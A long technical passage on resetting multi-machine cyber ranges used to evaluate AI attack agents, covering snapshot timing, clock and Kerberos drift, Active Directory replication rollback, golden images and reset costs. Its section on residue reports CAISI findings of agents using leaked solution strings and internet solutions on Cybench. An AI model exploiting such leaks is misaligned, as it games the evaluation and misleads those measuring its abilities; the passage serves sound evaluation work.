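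Starting machines in a fixed order isn't enough, because a start command usually returns as soon as the virtual machine powers on, long before its services are ready. One OpenStack script restores three machines and starts them one after another without waiting in between. This may work every time on a fast server, but on a busy one, a program may fail to connect to a database that isn't running yet and stay down for the whole run.

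A better script tests each service from the machine that depends on it. For example, the workstation opens a file on the file server with a domain account, and the attacker machine loads a page from the web server. Checking only for an open port is less reliable, since some services accept connections before they can handle requests. The time limit for the run should start only after all the tests pass. If they don't pass within a set time, the operator should repeat the reset.

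Machines can also get out of sync after they are ready. Du and Kiekintveld use GHOSTS, a program that imitates users by browsing, logging on and copying files. When one virtual machine lagged, the same simulated users behaved differently in different copies of the network. Du and Kiekintveld name this as one cause of the variation in their results, but they didn't measure how much it contributed.

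### Clocks that jump

A memory snapshot includes the guest's clock, so a guest reverted to a three-week-old snapshot resumes with the old time. Its clock then jumps forward three weeks when the hypervisor's tools or a time server corrects it. After a disk-only revert, the guest boots and reads the virtual hardware clock, which normally shows the current time.

The clock's jump forward can invalidate a logon ticket that the memory snapshot preserved. Windows domains use the Kerberos protocol, which gives a user a temporary ticket at logon that lasts ten hours by default. The workstation may therefore resume with its user still logged on but with an expired ticket, and an attack that relies on that ticket will fail.

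Machines also correct their clocks at different times, so their clocks can differ by more than the five minutes Kerberos tolerates. If the domain controllers have already moved to the current date and the file server is still three weeks behind, logons to the file server can fail until its clock is corrected. An agent that tries the right password during this period may conclude that the password is wrong and never try it again.

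The operator can wait until all the clocks agree, or keep the whole range permanently at the baseline date. Sircles' *Setting a Hyper-V VMs Domain to Another Date* (2024) warns that restarting the Windows time service can return a domain to today's date unless the operator disables or blocks every time source. If the range stays at the baseline date, the attacker machine needs that date too, or Kerberos will reject its requests.

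Connecting to outside services also becomes difficult, because a machine set to last year will reject a website certificate issued this year. Burtsev and colleagues had a similar problem when the clocks in a suspended experiment stopped but those on Emulab's own servers kept running. They converted the timestamps in file-sharing messages in both directions, but they note that no general solution works for every outside service.

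### Passwords, certificates and licences that expire

If the range uses the current date, its baseline ages. By default, user passwords in a Windows domain expire after 42 days. If that policy applies to the backup account in the example, the intended route stops working six weeks after the builder last set the password. Machines in a domain also have their own passwords, which they change every 30 days, and Virtualization Howto's *Prevent Domain Trust Relationship Failed with Snapshots in a Lab* (2020) warns that restoring an old snapshot can break a machine's connection to the domain.

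Certificates expire as well. Some programs check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, which may require internet access. Ludus can block outside traffic during a test, but an example in its *Testing mode* allows connections to servers that provide revocation status.

Many labs use the evaluation version of Windows Server, which runs for 180 days. After that, the server shuts down every hour, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, so it would go down before the end of a 75-minute MHBench trial. Users can extend the evaluation period six times, according to Petri's *How To Extend Windows Server Evaluation*. But reverting to a snapshot undoes any extension made since it was taken, so the operator has to save a new baseline after each extension.

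Buying a licence later may not work for domain controllers. Microsoft does not allow a domain controller to be converted from the evaluation version to the full version, according to Dell's *Windows Server*, and Ludus gives a similar warning. The builder should install the licence before turning the server into a domain controller. Keeping the range at an old date postpones expiry, but it can also prevent activation. Activation fails when the server's clock differs drastically from the licence server's, according to Rackspace's *Common Windows issues*.

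Renewing a password or a licence changes the baseline, so an evaluator who does this halfway through a comparison should record which baseline each run used and preferably retest one of the earlier agents.

### Stale addresses and half-open connections

Machines and network devices store information about how to reach each other, such as an address table that matches each machine's network address to the hardware address of its network card. If a reset gives the web server a new virtual card, a router outside the reset may keep sending packets to the old card's address until the entry expires, which usually takes minutes. An agent may also have planted false entries to redirect traffic. Reverting the guests removes these entries from their own tables but not from the router's.

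Many machines lease their network address from a server for a fixed period, which is eight days by default on Windows servers. If the clocks jump forward three weeks after a revert, every lease will have expired, and the machines will have to request an address again. They usually get the same one, but if the workstation gets a different one, a firewall rule or scripted attack that uses the old address will miss it. The builder can prevent this by assigning fixed addresses.

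A connection is half-open when one machine still has it in memory and the other doesn't. This can happen when the operator resumes the web server from a memory snapshot but boots the file server from disk. If the web server sends data over their old connection, the file server replies that no such connection exists, and the web server can open a new one. A program that only waits for incoming data gets no such reply and may wait indefinitely. If it has turned on the operating system's check for dead connections, it may still wait two hours under the usual default.

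Even a consistent memory snapshot of both servers may not preserve the connection. Many firewalls keep a list of open connections and silently discard packets that don't belong to any of them. As with the block list in the example, a revert doesn't restore this list or any rules the cloud platform stores. Shutting down every machine before taking the baseline avoids half-open connections between them, because each program has to open new connections after it starts.

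## What a revert does to a Windows domain

A Windows domain keeps its user accounts, machine accounts and groups in a database called Active Directory. The two domain controllers in the example network each hold a copy and keep the copies in sync through replication, which depends on counters that only go up. Reverting one controller sets its counter back, and the two copies can then hold different accounts and passwords without any error.

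### How replication keeps track of changes

Each controller numbers its changes with an update sequence number (USN), which goes up with every write. Each copy of the database also has an invocation ID. According to Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)*, the USN and invocation ID together identify a write, so the combination must never repeat. If the example's controllers are DC1 and DC2, and DC1's invocation ID is A, every other controller identifies DC1's change number 801 as A-801.

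DC2 stores the highest USN it has received from DC1, called its high-water mark for DC1, and requests only changes above it. With each request, DC2 also sends its up-to-dateness vector, which lists the latest change from each controller in the domain that DC2 has received by any route. DC1 leaves out changes the vector already covers, as Microsoft's *Virtualizing domain controllers with Hyper-V* describes. The two records are almost the same in a domain with two controllers, but when there is a third, the vector stops DC2 from receiving the same change from both DC1 and DC3.

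A proper restore from a backup gives the database a new invocation ID. In Microsoft's example, a controller at USN 1,000 is restored from a backup taken at USN 500, and its invocation ID changes from A to B. The partner keeps its entry for A at 1,000 and starts a new one for B at 500. After the restored controller makes 100 more changes, the partner has B at 600 and has missed no changes. A revert by itself doesn't create a new invocation ID, because the ID is stored on the disk and goes back with everything else.

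### A rollback from 1,000 to 800

Suppose the operator took the baseline snapshots when DC1 was at USN 800 and DC2 had received every change up to that point. During the run, DC1 makes another 200 changes. One of them, USN 870, is the agent's change to the backup account's password. DC2 copies all 200. The operator then reverts DC1 and leaves DC2 running. The table shows what happens if no protection takes effect.

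| Moment | DC1's USN | DC2's mark for DC1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 800 | 800 | The copies match |
| End of the first run | 1,000 | 1,000 | Both have the agent's password |
| After DC1's revert | 800 | 1,000 | DC1 has the old password, DC2 the agent's |
| 200 changes later | 1,000 | 1,000 | DC2 has asked for changes above 1,000 and received none |
| 10 changes later | 1,010 | 1,010 | DC2 has received only numbers 1,001 to 1,010 |

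DC2 ignores the second set of changes numbered 801 to 1,000 because it already has changes with those numbers and that invocation ID. If a simulated administrator creates a user account on DC1 and DC1 numbers that new change 850, the account never reaches DC2.

DC1 doesn't get the first set of changes back either. DC2 still has the agent's password, but doesn't send it to DC1 because its records show that DC1 made that change. Replication works normally again from change 1,001 onwards, but the earlier difference between the two controllers remains.

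The outcome is different if the agent sets the password on DC2. The revert also rolls back DC1's record of the changes it has received from DC2, so DC1 requests the recent changes again and receives the agent's password. What survives the reset therefore depends on which controller handled the agent's request, and the agent may not have chosen that controller.

Administrators can easily overlook a rollback. Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* describes a case in which an administrator copies an old disk image back onto one of three controllers. That controller loses 40 changes: ten password resets, ten users, ten computers and ten groups. The usual replication tool reports no errors. The difference shows up only when someone compares the accounts on the controllers, or when a user can't log on.

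### Event 2095 and the quarantine

Since Windows Server 2003 Service Pack 1, domain controllers have checked for one sign of a rollback. If DC1 answers a request with a USN that DC2 has already acknowledged, and DC1's invocation ID hasn't changed, DC1's database must have been reverted to an earlier state. DC1 then logs event 2095, stops replicating in both directions, and pauses its Net Logon service so that users and machines can't change their passwords on it.

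According to the event's text, the most probable cause is an improper restore, and the administrator should demote the controller by force, which removes its role in the domain. Newer log entries can overwrite the event, but the registry entry "Dsa Not Writable", with the value 4, remains as evidence. Microsoft warns against deleting this entry, because doing so lifts the quarantine without repairing the database.

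The quarantine stops the copies from drifting further apart, which helps a company that has an administrator to deal with the event. In an unattended range, it keeps the copies inconsistent for the whole of the next run. It can also remove an attack path, because any attack that involves setting a new password through DC1 will fail.

Windows misses the rollback if DC1 gets past 1,000 before DC2 next requests changes. In another of Microsoft's examples, a controller at USN 2,000 creates 100 users, is reverted to its snapshot and creates 150 different users. It is then at 2,150, and its partner, which had reached 2,100, accepts the last 50 of the new users but never receives the first 100. A run with few changes can cause more trouble than one with many, because if the run added only 20, the reverted controller needs just 21 new changes to pass the USN its partner had reached unnoticed.

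### VM-Generation ID

Since Windows Server 2012, domain controllers have used the VM-Generation ID to detect reverts. The hypervisor presents this random 128-bit number through a virtual device. Windows lists this device as "Microsoft Hyper-V Generation Counter" even on VMware (Nobel, 2025, *The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 1*). A domain controller saves the number in its own database, in a field that it doesn't replicate.

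According to *The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 3* (Nobel, 2025), the hypervisor must not change the number when the machine restarts or moves to another physical server, or when an operator takes or deletes a snapshot. Windows compares the device's number with the saved one at every boot and at every write to the Active Directory database. It detects a disk-only revert at boot and a revert to a memory snapshot at the next write.

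When the numbers differ, the domain controller takes a new invocation ID. In the example, DC1's invocation ID changes to B at 800, and DC2 accepts change 801 because it has not received a change with that number under ID B.

The controller also discards its pool of account identifiers. Every account in a domain has an identifier that ends in a number, and Windows grants permissions to the identifier, not to the account's name. One controller, the RID master, gives the others these numbers in blocks. If the agent creates account number 1,610 on DC1 and the account reaches DC2, DC1's block will still list 1,610 as unused after the revert. If DC1 gave that number to a new account, two accounts would share one identifier, and each would have the other's permissions. DC1 therefore requests a new block. It may be unable to create accounts until the RID master is running, which is another reason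 to wait for all the controllers before starting the agent.

Finally, the controller performs a non-authoritative restore, in which it treats its partners' data as correct and copies whatever it is missing. The restore covers the database and SYSVOL, a shared folder that contains the domain's policies and logon scripts.

In the last step, the safeguard restores the controller's latest data. That helps a company that reverted the controller by accident, but it undoes an evaluator's reset. In the example, DC2 still has the agent's password and sends it to DC1 because DC1 has a new invocation ID. Soon both controllers have the password and any accounts the agent created, and nothing reports an error.

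Changes that hadn't reached a replication partner before the revert are lost for good, according to Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration*. The next run may therefore start with the agent's earlier changes still in place but without those it made in the last seconds of the previous run.

Microsoft and Nobel both treat the mechanism as a way to recover from a mistake, and neither recommends routine reverts. In *The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 2*, Nobel (2025) says that taking and deleting snapshots does not harm a domain controller, but he thinks nobody should revert one to a snapshot. His reasons apply to a domain that has to keep its history. A range operator wants to erase that history, but has to erase it from every controller.

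### Resets that Windows doesn't notice

VM-Generation ID changes only if the software that performs the reset changes it. Copying an old virtual disk file over the current one rolls back the database but leaves the ID unchanged, as does using backup software to restore the disk as an ordinary file. Microsoft lists both as operations that safe restore doesn't support. Dirteam's *Active Directory Virtualization Safeguards with VM-GenerationID on VMware vSphere* (2019) also notes that storage-level changes don't trigger the safeguards.

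Many home-made resets use a script that shuts DC1 down, deletes its overlay and creates an empty one. This replaces the disk's contents without notifying the guest. Whether Windows detects the change depends on how the script starts the machine again.

| Set-up | ID after the reset | Does Windows notice the revert? |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU without the device, which is the default | None | No |
| QEMU with a fixed ID | Unchanged | No |
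| QEMU with the ID set to "auto" | New each time QEMU starts | Yes, but an ordinary shutdown and start looks the same |
| Proxmox's own rollback command | New, if the machine has an ID | Yes |
| Proxmox, with the disk replaced by hand | Unchanged | No |

In QEMU, the operator can set a machine's generation ID only on the command line that starts it. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* explains that the developers deliberately left out a command to change the ID later. Someone had already pointed out in an old Red Hat bug tracker entry that reverting a running guest would need such a command. Loading a snapshot inside a running QEMU process therefore can't give the guest a new ID, even if the machine has the device.

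Proxmox gives every new virtual machine a VM generation ID unless the operator sets the value to 0, according to Proxmox's *qm*. A draft patch, *[PATCH qemu-server] fix #1908*, generates a new ID whenever Proxmox rolls a machine back to a snapshot. Lamprecht (2018), in *applied*, accepted a version that generates the ID when someone creates or reconfigures the machine, and no longer at each start, so replacing the disk by hand leaves the ID unchanged. Machines created before this 2018 change may have no ID. Windows can treat the addition of the ID device as a revert, so the operator should add it before taking the baseline.

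Software built on top of a hypervisor may handle the ID differently. In the Proxmox forum thread *API*, a user reports that restoring a machine with Veeam's backup software left its ID unchanged. This is one person's test, but any operator can repeat it by comparing the ID before and after a reset.

Many tools control QEMU through a library called libvirt. A patch that Privoznik (2018) reviews in *qemu* makes libvirt generate a new ID when it restores a machine or starts one from a snapshot, if the machine is configured to have an ID. But libvirt also starts temporary machines, of which it keeps no record. According to a message in the thread *conf*, libvirt can't distinguish a normal boot of such a machine from a boot after a revert, so the program that calls libvirt has to supply the ID. Not all programs do, and Red Hat's *[RFE] Add VM Generation ID (VMGenID) Support in OpenShift Virtualization*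 is a request to add the feature to a platform that already runs on QEMU and libvirt.

### Reverting every controller at once

If the operator reverts DC1 and DC2 together, no controller is left to send the agent's changes back. When both snapshots come from the same shutdown, the counters also match. DC1's counter and DC2's mark for DC1 return to 800, so the next change, number 801, is new to both controllers.

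Taking live snapshots one after another can leave the domain controllers inconsistent after a revert. If the operator snapshots DC1 at USN 800, and DC2 receives DC1's changes up to 810 before its own snapshot, DC2's mark for DC1 is ten ahead of DC1 after every revert. This is an inconsistent cut like the one with form 41, and it means each run starts with a small USN rollback.

VM-Generation ID causes a different problem when a range operator reverts all of a domain's controllers together, as a clean baseline requires. Each controller detects a new ID, marks its copy of SYSVOL as non-authoritative, and waits for a partner with an authoritative copy. Because no partner has one, SYSVOL replication halts, though Microsoft states that the database still replicates normally. Microsoft advises against restoring all of a domain's controllers simultaneously.

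An attack can depend on this folder. Suppose the intended route is to edit a logon script on DC1 and wait for the workstation to run it. If the workstation reads its scripts from DC2, it never receives the edited version.

The operator can repair SYSVOL after each revert with a script that marks one controller's copy as authoritative. Microsoft suggests using the PDC emulator, a controller with some special duties. The agent shouldn't start until the other controllers have finished copying from it.

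Another solution is to keep VM-Generation ID unchanged. If every controller returns to the same shutdown baseline, USN rollback doesn't occur, so the safeguard isn't needed. Not triggering it also keeps the controllers from marking their SYSVOL copies as non-authoritative. A disk-only overlay reset, which is dangerous for a single controller, is therefore the cleaner method when all of them are reset together. On a hypervisor that always changes the ID, the builder can disable the guest's driver before taking the baseline, using a registry value that Rickard Nobel AB describes. An operator who later reverts a single controller then has no protection against USN rollback. Microsoft doesn't support this method. The only rollback it supports for a domain controller is a restore with backup software designed for Active Directory.

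A range with only one domain controller avoids most of these problems because there is no second copy of the directory to conflict with the first. But it can't support attacks that depend on replication between controllers, and it is less like a company's network.

A baseline can also become too old to restore safely. When someone deletes an account, the domain controllers keep a marker, called a tombstone, so that the deletion can spread. They discard it after a set time, usually 180 days. Microsoft warns against storing a domain controller's saved state for longer than this, because resuming it can interfere with replication. If the clocks move to the current date after a revert, controllers from a seven-month-old baseline appear not to have replicated for seven months, and may stop replicating. The operator should start the range and save a new baseline before the old one reaches the age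 limit.

### Machine account passwords

A Windows machine uses the password of its domain account to set up a protected connection to a domain controller, and the controller checks users' logons over that connection. The machine changes this password every 30 days by default. It saves the new password on its disk, and the controllers save the matching value in Active Directory. Administrators call this shared secret the machine's trust with the domain.

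Suppose the workstation in the example last changed its password on 10 February, and the operator takes the baseline on 1 March. To save time, the operator reverts only the workstation after each run. This works until 12 March, when the workstation sets a new password during a run and the controllers record it. The next revert restores the workstation's old password. The controllers can then refuse its connection, and Windows reports that the trust relationship has failed.

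Every later run starts with the same fault, because each revert restores the workstation's old password. An evaluator who tested one model before 12 March and another afterwards might see a drop in the success rate and attribute it to the second model. An agent can also cause the fault earlier, because some attacks change a machine account's password directly.

An operator who logs on to check the workstation may miss this kind of fault, because local accounts still work and Windows may accept a domain user whose credentials it has cached.

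Reverting the whole range together prevents a password mismatch, because the workstation and the domain controllers return to the same machine account password. The domain doesn't lock out a machine whose password is more than 30 days old, since the machine initiates password changes. After a revert to an old baseline, the workstation may change its password early in each run, and the next full revert undoes the change on both sides.

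If some machines have to stay up between runs, the builder can use a Windows policy to turn off automatic machine password changes before taking the baseline. The policy has to apply to every member of the domain. An agent can still change a machine's password during an attack, so the operator has to revert the controllers after such a run. If a machine has already lost its trust with the domain, the operator has to reset its password, for example with `netdom resetpwd`, and then save a new baseline that includes the repair.

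### What the agent sees

An agent working over the network can see refused logons and lists of accounts but not USNs or invocation IDs, so it has to guess the cause.

| State after the reset | What the agent sees | What it may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One controller reverted, no protection | The password from the configuration file works with DC1 and fails with DC2; an account appears in one list and is missing from another | It mistyped the password or misread the list |
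| One controller in quarantine | DC1 refuses to change a password | The account it controls has too few rights |
| One controller reverted, protection works | The password from the configuration file fails everywhere | The file is out of date, or a decoy |
| All controllers reverted, SYSVOL halted | An edited logon script never runs on the workstation | It edited the wrong script |
| Workstation reverted alone after a password change | The workstation refuses valid domain accounts | The stolen password is wrong |

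The mismatch between controllers is the most confusing problem, because the result can change from one attempt to the next. In Microsoft's example, users get "access denied" or "incorrect password" only occasionally, depending on which controller handles the logon. An agent that retries the same password may get in after a few extra steps, but one that discards it after the first refusal loses the only route to the file server.

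An evaluator can't identify this fault from the transcript alone, because a wrong password would produce the same error message. The evaluator can recognize it by trying the same account against each domain controller, or by running a health check on the domain before the agent starts.

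## Golden images and rebuilding from code

A rebuild avoids the rollback problems of a reverted domain because it never restores an old database. The operator destroys both domain controllers and creates a new domain, whose counters start from the beginning. But the operator then has to configure the whole network again, and the result can differ slightly each time.

### A rebuild from start to finish

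Builders often use Packer to make the golden images, Terraform to create machines from them, and Ansible to configure the machines once they are running.

In the example network, the web server and the attacker machine run Linux and the other four machines run Windows. For each operating system, Packer starts a temporary virtual machine from an installation disc image and answers the installer's prompts from a prepared file. It then installs updates and common software, shuts the machine down and saves it as a template. This stage is slow because it includes a full Windows installation, but the builder repeats it only when the image has to change.

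Terraform reads files that list the machines and networks the builder wants. It keeps a record of what it has created and has the hypervisor or cloud platform create whatever is missing. To reset the range, the operator has to use Terraform to destroy the six machines before applying the files again. Otherwise, Terraform finds six machines of the right size on the right networks and reports that nothing needs to change. It doesn't check inside the guests, so it can't detect the agent's script on the web server, and it can also miss changed settings on the platform itself.

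Other build scripts need the same precaution. OpenStack's *multi node aio* instructions for building a test cloud allow users to rerun the build script at any time but recommend destroying the virtual machines first.

Ansible then connects to each new machine and runs a playbook, which is a file of tasks in a fixed order. In the example, it creates the domain on DC1, adds DC2 as another controller, and joins the file server and the workstation to the domain. It then creates the backup account, gives it permission to read the target document, and puts the old configuration file containing the account's password on the web server. The playbook should set the password for both the account and the file from one variable. Otherwise, a builder might change it in only one place, and the agent could no longer use the intended route.

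If a task fails on one machine, Ansible by default stops working on that machine and continues with the others. The range can then have five finished machines and a file server that never joined the domain. The operator should start the agent only if every task succeeded on every machine. Rerunning the playbook is a reasonable repair, because no agent has used the machines yet.

If the code that builds a range makes random choices, the builder should save the generated network description and rebuild from that. Singer and colleagues generated 30 of their 40 MHBench environments with a program that chose two to four subnets with 7 to 15 hosts each, put goals on 30% of the hosts outside the external subnet, and picked a weakness at random for each step of the attack paths. In an environment they modelled by hand on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the file with the database passwords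 goes on one of two web servers, chosen at random. If the code chooses again at every rebuild, an agent that always starts with the first web server will find the file at once in some runs and much later in others.

### Full and linked clones

A full clone is a complete copy of the template's disk. A linked clone is a copy-on-write overlay on the template, so the hypervisor can create it in seconds and it takes up little space at first.

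Du and Kiekintveld run eight copies of a network of eight machines, each with 16 GiB of storage. Full clones of all 64 machines could occupy up to 1,024 GiB. Linked clones would need one base disk, plus whatever each machine had written since it started. Copying a 40-gigabyte disk at 500 megabytes a second takes 80 seconds, so making six full clones on the same storage takes eight minutes.

Full clones don't depend on the template, so the builder can delete the template or move a clone to another server. Linked clones need an unchanged template, so the builder updates the software by making a new template and creating new clones from it.

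Deleting a linked clone and creating another has almost the same effect on the disk as discarding a snapshot's overlay. But a snapshot used for reverts normally captures the machine after configuration, while a golden image usually contains only the operating system and common software. So although the hypervisor may create six linked clones in less than a minute, Ansible may then take half an hour to build the domain.

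Builders can shorten a rebuild by saving an image of each machine after configuration. They have to shut down all six machines before saving the images, for the same reason as with snapshots. Domain controllers cloned from the images may also have the SYSVOL problem that follows a full revert, because a hypervisor that supports VM-Generation ID gives each clone a new ID.

### Identifiers that clones must not share

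A clone starts with every identifier stored on the template's disk. The builder has to replace those that must be unique on a network.

| Identifier | What goes wrong if two machines share it | How the builder replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Network card address | The switch sends traffic to the wrong machine | The hypervisor normally assigns a new one to each clone |
| Host name | Name lookup returns the wrong machine | Ansible or a first-boot script sets it |
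| Linux machine ID | Both machines may receive the same network address | Empty the file before saving the image, so that Linux creates a new ID at boot |
| SSH host keys | Either server can pass for the other | Delete the keys before saving the image and create new ones at first boot |
| Windows security identifier (SID) | The machine may be unable to join the domain or log on to others | Run Sysprep before saving the image |

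Sysprep is Microsoft's tool for preparing a Windows installation for copying. It removes machine-specific details, and Windows creates new ones when the clone first starts.

A domain takes its security identifier (SID) from the machine that becomes its first controller. If the builder makes DC1 and the file server from the same image without running Sysprep, the file server can't join the domain because its SID is the same as the domain's. Two ordinary member machines with the same SID used to work together without much trouble, but since August 2025, updates for recent Windows versions such as Windows Server 2025 have blocked logons between them.

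Sysprep doesn't support domain controllers. The usual solution is to clone a plain Windows server and let Ansible turn it into a controller afterwards.

Identifiers have to be unique only among machines that can communicate. The web servers in two isolated copies of a range can have the same host name and even the same keys, because neither can reach the other. However, copies that share management software need distinct identifiers within that software. Du and Kiekintveld give every copy of the network the same images and settings, but add each copy's label to its host names, subnet identifiers and access rules to prevent name collisions.

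New identifiers can also cause failures in programs that store the old ones. For example, if the evaluation software checks the attacker machine's SSH host key, it may refuse to connect after a rebuild changes the key, until the operator updates the stored copy. A reference attack can also fail if its script contains the old domain's SID. The operator should check for such stored values before concluding that the rebuild went wrong.

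### Why running the playbook again isn't a rebuild

Most Ansible tasks describe a result, such as "this file exists", and Ansible changes the machine only if it doesn't already have that result. Running the same playbook twice on a new machine should therefore change nothing the second time, a property called idempotency.

Even though the playbook is idempotent, running it again without first destroying the machines does not reliably reset them after an agent run. The following tasks, for the web server in the example, show why.

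```yaml
- name: Create the upload folder
  ansible.builtin.file:
    path: /var/www/upload
    state: directory

- name: Install the old configuration file
  ansible.builtin.copy:
    src: old-config.php
    dest: /var/www/old-config.php

- name: Start the web server
  ansible.builtin.service:
    name: apache2
    state: started
```

During the run, the agent leaves its script in the upload folder and creates a local account called `support`. It also deletes the configuration file and stops the web server. The operator then runs the playbook again.

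| Agent's change | What the playbook requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the configuration file | The file exists with the right contents | Ansible copies it back |
| Stopped the web server | The service is running | Ansible starts it |
| Left a script in the upload folder | The folder exists | The script stays |
| Created the account `support` | Nothing | The account stays |

The next agent can still find the script and the account, even though the repair looks successful in Ansible's summary, which lists two changes and no failures.

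A task can also fail to correct something it does describe. Ansible's modules for user accounts have an option to set the password only when they create the account. If the builder chose that option for the backup account and the agent has changed the account's password, Ansible leaves the new password in place. Similarly, the setting `started` doesn't restart a service that is already running. If the agent changed the web server's settings and restarted it, Ansible can restore the settings file, but the server will keep using the agent's settings until something restarts it.

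Configuration drift is the growing difference between a machine and its description. After ten runs with only the playbook applied between them, the web server could contain scripts from ten agents. A rebuild discards the disk, so it removes all the scripts, including any that nobody knew about.

The builder could add a task that deletes any file in the upload folder that the playbook doesn't list, though repeating this for other folders amounts to writing a cleanup script. The method works for folders that should contain only known files, but not for the whole disk, because the operating system creates thousands of files that no playbook lists.

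### The same code can produce a different range

A range can also drift between rebuilds with no agent involved. If the playbook installs the latest version of a program, a range built in March may differ from one built in June. The newer version may even fix the vulnerability that the attack relies on.

Meta's *Autonomous Offensive Cyber Operations* includes instructions for a test in which an agent on a Kali Linux machine attacks one Windows server. The instructions identify the cloud image for each machine by its exact ID, so every user can start from the same disks. But the next step installs a standard collection of attack tools on the Kali machine without specifying versions, so two evaluators who follow the instructions months apart may give their agents different tools.

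The builder can specify a version for every package or keep local copies of them all. It is simpler to install everything once, save the result as a golden image, and record its checksum, a short value that changes if the file does. Every rebuild from that image uses the same software, as long as the playbook doesn't download anything new.

Some differences between rebuilds are useful. The playbook sets the account passwords again and issues new certificates, which restarts their expiry periods and solves the problem of an ageing baseline. But it also means that two rebuilds are never byte-identical, so the operator can't check them by comparing whole disks.

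### Residue stored in the baseline

Before saving an image, a careful builder checks that the attack works. In the example, the builder breaks into the web server, reads the configuration file and fetches the document. If the builder then saves images from those machines, the leftovers of the test become part of the baseline. The web server's command history may contain the exact commands used in the attack, and the test script may still be in the upload folder.

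Every reset then restores these leftovers. They don't make one run depend on another, but they give each agent an advantage that the builder didn't intend, so all the success rates may be too high. Comparing the range with its baseline won't reveal the problem, because the baseline contains the leftovers too.

The test can also make the range harder. If it crashes the vulnerable service or locks the backup account, and the builder saves the image in that state, agents can't use the intended route in any run.

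The build process can also leave credentials behind. The file that answers the Windows installer's questions can contain an administrator's password, and Windows may keep a copy. Ansible needs an account with full rights on each machine, and builders often use the same account everywhere. Many ready-made images for Vagrant, another tool for creating virtual machines, come with an administrator account named `vagrant` whose password is also `vagrant`. An agent that guesses it can take over the machine without using any weakness the builder planted. Deleting the account after configuration prevents this, as does allowing it to log in only from the management network.

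Evaluators have found answers in test environments. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published examples from its own evaluations. In one, agents working on a task from Cybench, a benchmark of past capture-the-flag challenges, found a solution string that someone had accidentally included in the task's configuration file. CAISI does not say how many runs were affected. It also cites OpenAI's description of solution files and other artefacts left in test environments.

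Solution contamination is CAISI's term for an agent solving a task with information that the evaluator didn't intend to provide and that a real attacker or programmer wouldn't have. In coding tasks, a program's version history can contain the later fix for the bug that the agent has to correct. CAISI found some runs in which Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in such a history, but none in which it viewed the actual solution. The presence of an answer in the environment therefore doesn't prove that an agent used it. CAISI searched the transcripts with a language model and had people check the successful cases the model found, so CAISI may have missed others.

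These cases come from single challenges and coding tasks, and there is no comparable count for multi-host ranges. But a range has more disks where an answer can remain, and each machine may have its own builder and installation files.

Leftover answers may also change how models rank, because a more thorough agent is more likely to find them. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 found and used solutions from the internet and one case in which o3 did. It identified none for the other models it checked, and it describes GPT-5 and o3 as more recent and more capable models. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a leak can help some models more than others.

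Infrastructure as code lists every planted password and vulnerability, so an agent that can read it has all the answers. A builder who copies the project folder to the attacker machine to install tools has to delete the folder before saving the image. The code for MHBench is public, so an agent with internet access could look up the network it is attacking. Singer and colleagues note that future models may also learn the environments from their training data, and suggest keeping some tests private.

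The safest procedure is to save the image before testing it. The builder creates the machines from code, shuts them down and saves the images. The builder then runs the test attack only on clones and deletes them afterwards. If the attack fails, the builder corrects the code and rebuilds from it, instead of repairing and saving the tested machine.

Before releasing an image, the builder can also search it for the answer, the planted passwords and the name of the test script. The backup password should appear in the old configuration file on the web server, and any other copy that an agent could read is a mistake. This search would have found the string in CAISI's configuration file. It won't find a compressed or encoded copy, or a document that describes the route in different words.

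### Single-use machines

Evaluators can avoid resets by using each machine only once. In Meta's test of one attacker and one target, the evaluator lists pairs of machines in a file, and the software writes one prompt for each pair. Meta recommends using each pair only once "to ensure the hosts are in a known good state" for every run.

Reuse would be risky with Meta's target. The agent starts with the password of an ordinary account on the Windows server. A welcome file in a public folder names an administrator whose password is easy to guess. The ordinary account can write to that folder, so an agent could delete or overwrite the file, and the next agent on the same pair would not have the clue.

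An evaluator who tests several models can easily break the recommendation by accident. The prompts contain the addresses of particular machines, and the command that starts the test accepts more than one model. If two models receive the same prompt file, both will attack the same machines, so each model should have its own file with its own pairs.

Single-use machines still have to be built from the same images and code, or the runs will start from different states. Using new machines also doesn't remove state stored outside them, and Meta's attacker and target machines can both reach the internet.

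Building a new network for every run takes few resources when the network has two machines, but many when it is large. Testing one system five times in each of MHBench's 40 environments takes 200 runs. With a new network for each run, the operator would create between 4,400 and 10,000 machines in total, but could delete each network before creating the next.

Other ranges combine these methods differently. Ludus, a range builder for Proxmox, creates templates with Packer and configures machines with Ansible. Its users can return to a snapshot or destroy the range and redeploy it. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is an open-source Windows network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, and its standard version has five virtual machines in three domains. It was designed for people practising attacks, who can continue on the same network from one day to the next, so evaluators who use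 it have to add a reset before every run.

| Range | Machines | How builders create it | Reset between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, by Singer and colleagues | 22 to 50 | Python and Ansible on OpenStack | Not described in the paper |
| Meta's test | 2 | Standard cloud images and a list of changes | A new pair, as Meta recommends |
| Du and Kiekintveld's network | 8 | Identical images on OpenStack | Revert of all eight machines |
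| Ludus | User's choice | Packer templates and Ansible | Revert or rebuild |
| GOAD | 5 in the standard version | Vagrant or Terraform, then Ansible | User's choice |

The missing description matters most for MHBench, because its reliability figures count how many of five trials succeeded. Infrastructure as code lets the team do a full rebuild before each trial, but a reader can't tell whether the five trials in an environment started on new machines, reverted machines or machines that the previous trial had used.

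### What resets cost

If a run takes *T* minutes and the reset takes *R*, resets take up *R* / (*T* + *R*) of the range's time. With 75-minute runs and 10-minute resets, that is 10 / 85, or about 12%.

Singer and colleagues based their estimate of the full experiment on nine attacking systems, ten language models, 40 environments and five trials of each combination, or 18,000 trials in total. At 75 minutes each, the trials would take 937 days on a single range. A ten-minute reset before each trial would add 125 days, bringing the total to about 1,062 days.

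The 937-day total is based on every trial using its whole time limit. Successful attacks by Singer and colleagues' own system took between 12 and 54 minutes, so many trials could end sooner, and resets would then take up a larger share of the time. A 10-minute reset after a 12-minute attack would take up 45% of the range's time.

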